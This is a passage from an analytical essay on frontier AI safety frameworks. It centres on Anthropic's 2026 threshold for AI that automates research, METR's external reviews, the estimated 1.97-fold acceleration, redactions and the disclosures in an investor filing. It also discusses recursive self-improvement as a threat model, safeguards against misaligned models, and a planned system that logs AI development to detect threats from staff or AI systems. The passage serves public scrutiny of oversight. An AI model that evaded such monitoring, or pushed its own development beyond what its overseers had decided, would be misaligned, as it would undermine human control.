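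SaferAI's scores give this objection some support. No company scored above 10% for having a process to discover kinds of risk not yet listed. The median score for safeguards against misaligned models was 6%. Anthropic and OpenAI have also had trouble telling whether a model was over a threshold, which suggests that testing is harder than assumed in the frameworks.

A company could answer that it doesn't need to be certain about any of this, because it acts when in doubt and revises its list of dangers as it learns. Acting when in doubt helps with dangers the company already tests for, but not with those it hasn't thought of, since no test result would give it cause for doubt. Anthropic also answers that less careful developers would take the lead if it stopped. That is a reason to continue despite the uncertainty, but not a reason to believe that the thresholds are in the right place.

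## Anthropic's automated research threshold, from wording to verdict

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute had to grade companies mostly on what they publish. Outsiders have seen more of the evidence behind Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates research. In 2026 METR twice reviewed the company's verdict on this threshold with access to private material. Anthropic also revised the threshold's wording twice that year, and in November it told investors that it had met the threshold.

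### Two ways to meet the threshold

The threshold covers AI systems that can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams. It applies to fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests models only on AI research, where it thinks they are probably strongest and easiest to assess. Faster AI research could also bring every other danger in the policy sooner.

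A model could meet the threshold by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. The other way is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has four conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI abilities overall to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI.
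- That rate is also twice the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- Automation of research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Anthropic explains in a footnote that doubling the rate of progress means fitting two normal years of progress into one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before, and better algorithms get three times as much out of each unit. Together these give a 9-fold scale-up. Because progress of this kind multiplies from year to year, the company would need roughly an 81-fold scale-up (9 × 9) in one year to double the rate. An 18-fold scale-up would be only about 1.3 times the normal rate.

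According to the footnote, doubling researchers' productivity is also not the same as doubling the rate of progress. If AI helped researchers improve algorithms 9-fold in a year instead of 3-fold, but computing power still tripled, the scale-up would be 27-fold. Research would have doubled in speed, but overall progress would be one and a half times the normal rate, well short of the threshold.

This is by far the most exact of Anthropic's thresholds. It has a number, a baseline and a worked example, and it describes the required performance clearly by the standard of Kane's lifeguards. But part of the baseline has to be estimated, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would be progressing today without AI.

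### How the wording changed

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024. In March 2025 it split the threshold into two levels, one for a model that could fully automate entry-level AI research and one for a model that could dramatically accelerate progress. The current policy has no entry-level threshold. Anthropic writes that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards, but does not mention that it used to have one.

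The first of the 2026 revisions, version 3.1, took effect on 2 April. Anthropic described the changes as mostly clarifications, but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to how it applies this threshold, which it said would better reflect its original intent. The change log doesn't identify the substantive changes, so readers have to compare the two versions to find them, and have no stated reason to test them against.

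Anthropic explained the second revision, version 3.4 of 8 July, much better. Staff had asked whether the threshold would be crossed if overall AI progress was steady or slowing, but still dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. For example, progress without AI might have fallen to half its old rate because the easy discoveries had run out, while AI tools doubled it, keeping the overall rate unchanged. Anthropic decided that this should not count, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, which speeds it up again. In the example, progress might just continue at the same pace.

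That argument is specific enough for outsiders to dispute. They might reply that a company in this position would depend on AI for half its progress, and that its staff might already struggle to follow what the AI was doing. Anthropic could answer that its threshold for misaligned systems covers that danger. Either way, the revision narrowed the automated research threshold by ruling out a case that some readers thought it included.

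Anthropic made this change just before applying the threshold. Its August Risk Report assessed its models as they stood on 15 July, a week after the new wording took effect. The question about slowing progress is a natural one, and the answer would be reasonable at any time. But Anthropic doesn't say in the log whether its verdict on the July models would have differed under the old wording. It concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

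### The February report and the staff survey

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, was far from able to fully automate research. The model could already complete long software engineering tasks to a high standard. Anthropic hoped to develop new ways to assess research ability, "especially as current methods saturate". Models were getting close to the top scores, so the company was losing the kind of evidence most like an exam.

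Anthropic also surveyed its own staff about their use of the model. METR reviewed this part of the report in May, using some non-public material. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence was not enough to show this.

METR mostly criticized the survey. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

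Suppose 15 researchers are asked in a survey whether a model could do a colleague's job. Fourteen answer no and one leaves the question blank. If the company reports that none of the 15 said yes, a reader will assume that all 15 said no. Even if they had, as many as about 18% of the company's researchers could still think the model could do the job, at the usual 95% confidence level. Respondents who work together may also share blind spots, and surveying more people from the same offices wouldn't fix that.

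METR also thought the argument had a gap, because Anthropic had concentrated on whether a model could automate research completely. AI could speed research up a great deal before then, and that could be dangerous too. METR recommended a larger survey with finer answer options, and evidence that would give earlier warning.

METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on what Anthropic presented. It agreed because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a major field. An exam board would call this external evidence, and it came from people who had no part in the original verdict. Anthropic planned to revise the section in response, and METR wrote a second version of its review to account for the expected changes. In that version, *Review of “Risks from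 automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

### August: 1.97 against a line at 2

According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based evaluations had saturated by August. The company now rated the risk from automated research "low", up from "very low" in February, and did so with noticeably less conviction.

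The question had also changed from what a model can do on a test to how fast the company was progressing. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's production systems. This shows that Anthropic used AI heavily, but not how AI affected the pace of progress. Code is only one input to research, and staff may ask for much more of it once it takes little effort to produce.

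In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public version did not show how close the estimate was to the threshold.

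METR received the private version and published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. It calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would mean a scale-up of about 76-fold instead of 81-fold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

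Both descriptions are true, but they could lead to different decisions. "Less than two" implies that Anthropic had not reached the threshold, while "roughly two" implies that the measurement can't settle whether it had. An estimate of 1.97 could show that the true figure was below 2 only if its margin of error were smaller than 0.03, and AI progress can't be measured that precisely.

METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. Zinner reports that METR also said most of the relevant researchers, both its own and Anthropic's, leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed it by then. This is about as close as any AI company has come to showing how far two groups of judges agree on a threshold. It still falls well short of what an exam board would report, because "most" could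 mean six people in ten or nine in ten, and the two groups had talked to each other before giving their views.

The disagreement also extended to causes. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had produced the speed-up of 2025, but believed its models had become a key factor in sustaining the faster trend. The cause matters because one condition compares the current pace with the fastest extended progress that owed little to AI. If the faster pace of 2025 counts as that baseline, the threshold rises. For example, if that pace was 1.3 times the older rate and lasted for three generations of models, Anthropic would have to reach 2.6 times the older rate, well above 1.97.

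### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Alongside the review, METR published a wider study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had much better access for it than in September, when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release. For that earlier evaluation, METR (2026) had ten business days with the model and set it five tasks, including a low-budget version of a contest in training a small language model quickly. METR asked whether AI was dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research, but did not set out to check compliance with any threshold in the company's policy.

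The new study took eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on it. The staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic didn't pay METR but supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

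METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure was as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the result depends on which models are included. A reader looking only at public models could argue that ability jumped once and otherwise kept rising at the same pace. Recent internal models make that harder to believe, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier system card, to about 1.9.

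| Estimate | Acceleration | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August | Less than 2 | None given |
| Leading indicator in the private report, as METR calculated it | 1.97 | None given |
| METR's index estimate for Anthropic's models, November | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% interval) |
| The same index, with other reasonable methods of analysis | Varies | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same index, including models from all developers | 1.4 | None given |
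| METR's overall judgement, November | About 2 | About 1.3 to 3 |

If we treat the 95% interval as a rough statement of probability, there is about a 40% chance that the index estimate's true value is above 2. That would require action from a company that treats a threshold as crossed unless it can rule this out, but not from one that waits until a crossing is more likely than not. Anthropic took the first, more cautious approach to biological weapons with Claude Opus 4. Its wording for automated research leaves the standard of proof open, because the company only has to "determine" that the threshold is met.

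The interval also leaves out uncertainty about method. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the index. The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

The index also provides little information about messier work. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. A model can improve at those tasks without improving as much at deciding which research is worth doing.

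METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it. This supports the condition that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. But another condition, read literally, requires Anthropic to double the rate it would expect without AI. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2. A pace of 2 is only about 1.7 times that, short of the 2.4 needed to meet the condition.

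METR's figures are too rough to support much on their own, and dividing up the causes differently would change the answer slightly. AI may also have helped with research before October 2025, in which case the true pace without it is lower than the historical one. But two careful people could accept every number in METR's study and still disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, because one could compare the pace with the historical rate and the other with the rate Anthropic would manage today without AI. The policy requires both comparisons, and the second depends on a guess about what Anthropic could do without AI.

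Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the investigation as her colleagues' work, read the study and the policy and concluded in November that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Her view is compatible with that of the researchers who leaned the other way, because theirs concerned July. The difference shows how soon an answer can go out of date when the rate being measured keeps rising.

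### What readers could not see

Anthropic was allowed to remove non-public information from both of METR's November publications, and METR could disclose any such removals and whether its findings depended on the removed information. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

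This is a better reason for secrecy here than it would be for most business information, because the danger is AI progress that goes too fast, and a detailed account of how Anthropic sped up its research could help others do the same. Secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, so outsiders can't tell which purpose a particular redaction serves.

Mowshowitz regretted how much was redacted but thought the access METR got, which METR called unprecedented, was worth it. METR saw data on each stage of training, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model, but it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

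METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know, for example, that an analysis of possible bottlenecks exists, but they can't read it. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. This finding bears directly on the condition about even greater acceleration, but readers have to take much of it on trust.

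Their trust has some basis. METR had criticised Anthropic in May, which it would have been unlikely to do if it were only trying to please the company. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together. Seeing the evidence might therefore not settle the question for an outsider, but it would let other specialists make their own estimates, and an exam board would want a second independent estimate before relying on the first. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress should obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary. That would let Congress read the evidence without making it public.

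### The filing and the system card

Anthropic announced its own verdict in the filing for its planned first sale of shares to the public, in which American law requires a company to describe the risks to investors. Zinner compared the three versions of the filing and found that Anthropic had changed its account of this threshold twice in sixteen days.

On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it reported in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it had determined the threshold was met. It based this verdict on how fast it was progressing overall and on its expectations for future models, not on its observations of current ones. It also removed a sentence saying that it had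 not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic judged that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and did not seem close to replacing all the company's research staff. The two documents are compatible because the system card assesses one model, while the filing concerns the pace of progress across models. The policy also lets Anthropic count a doubling it expects as well as one it observes.

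There is good reason to count expectations, because benchmark results lag behind research. By the time a new model's scores show faster progress, the research behind it is months old. OpenAI's fivefold speed-up has the same drawback. A company that waits for proof may get it only after the change it wanted to prepare for. Anthropic had just admitted that it had missed an earlier acceleration, which makes its decision to act on a forecast more convincing.

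Forecasts are hard for outsiders to check, though, and Anthropic kept these secret. Its filing did not state which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models, but Anthropic kept it from publishing them. Recent experience also gives little reason to trust anyone's forecasts in this area. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Both underestimated the acceleration, so their errors don't suggest that Anthropic was too quick to declare the threshold met, but they do suggest that an honest forecast would have a wide range.

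The share sale also makes Anthropic's motives hard to judge. When OpenAI decided that Astra had reached its Critical level, it accepted restrictions on its own product. Anthropic, by contrast, was selling about 801 million new shares at an expected $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion. Some investors might see a doubling of the pace of progress as a warning, but others would see it as a reason to buy. A company also has a legal reason to disclose too much when selling shares, because shareholders can sue over a risk it left out. Anthropic therefore did not clearly reach its verdict against its own interests, though this does not show that the verdict was wrong.

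The consequences of the verdict are also unclear. The policy includes plans for this threshold, among them ambitious security projects and an "eyes on everything" system that would log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats from staff or from AI systems. But Anthropic must get a full outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report when the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 has not crossed it. If a trend can meet the threshold without any model meeting it, the review requirement may not yet apply.

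Anthropic's commitment to delay development if it is clearly ahead of its competitors is broader, because it also covers a highly capable model that it "will imminently develop". The forecast could therefore matter a great deal, depending on when the expected models are due and what competitors have. In the filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" and that further reports would follow. It appears not to have published a fuller explanation of the determination by early December.

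### Whether a factor of 2 is the right line

Most of the argument in 2026 was about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Better data could narrow that disagreement, but it could not show that the threshold should be 2. Even if METR had measured the acceleration at 1.97 with no error, someone would still have to explain why 1.97 is acceptable and 2 is not.

Anthropic gives no reason for the number in its policy. It says the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, but that process need not begin at any particular speed. Suppose one company's pace has risen from 1.0 to 1.2 to 1.6 times normal in successive half-years, while another's jumped to 2.2 and has stayed there. The first looks much more like the start of a runaway process, although only the second has doubled its pace. Anthropic's condition about even greater acceleration would probably exclude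 the second company, but this route would miss the first unless Anthropic expected it to reach 2.

Other companies' choices do little to justify Anthropic's factor of 2. Google DeepMind gave a doubling as an example but later dropped the figure. OpenAI's Critical level requires a fivefold speed-up, but it is meant to mark a more serious danger and uses a different baseline. A factor of 2 may appeal partly because it is easy to understand and remember.

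A company could calculate its threshold from the time it needs to prepare. Suppose Anthropic needs 18 months to finish its planned security work, and a model that makes this security essential is three years away at the old pace. At twice that pace, the model arrives in 18 months, so 2 is the highest acceleration that leaves enough time for the work. If the work takes two years, the limit falls to 1.5, which Anthropic has probably already passed, based on METR's figures. Anthropic calls some of these projects "moonshot" research, so it can't be sure how long they will take or whether they will succeed. This uncertainty is a reason to set the threshold below the calculated limit, as a safety margin.

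METR's November review suggests that a factor of 2 was not too high a threshold for the July models. METR treats the threshold as an early warning, and it judged the catastrophic risk from those models to be low even though Anthropic might already have crossed it. The review is weaker evidence about their successors, because most of the danger from faster research lies in the models it produces, and faster research leaves less time to prepare for them.
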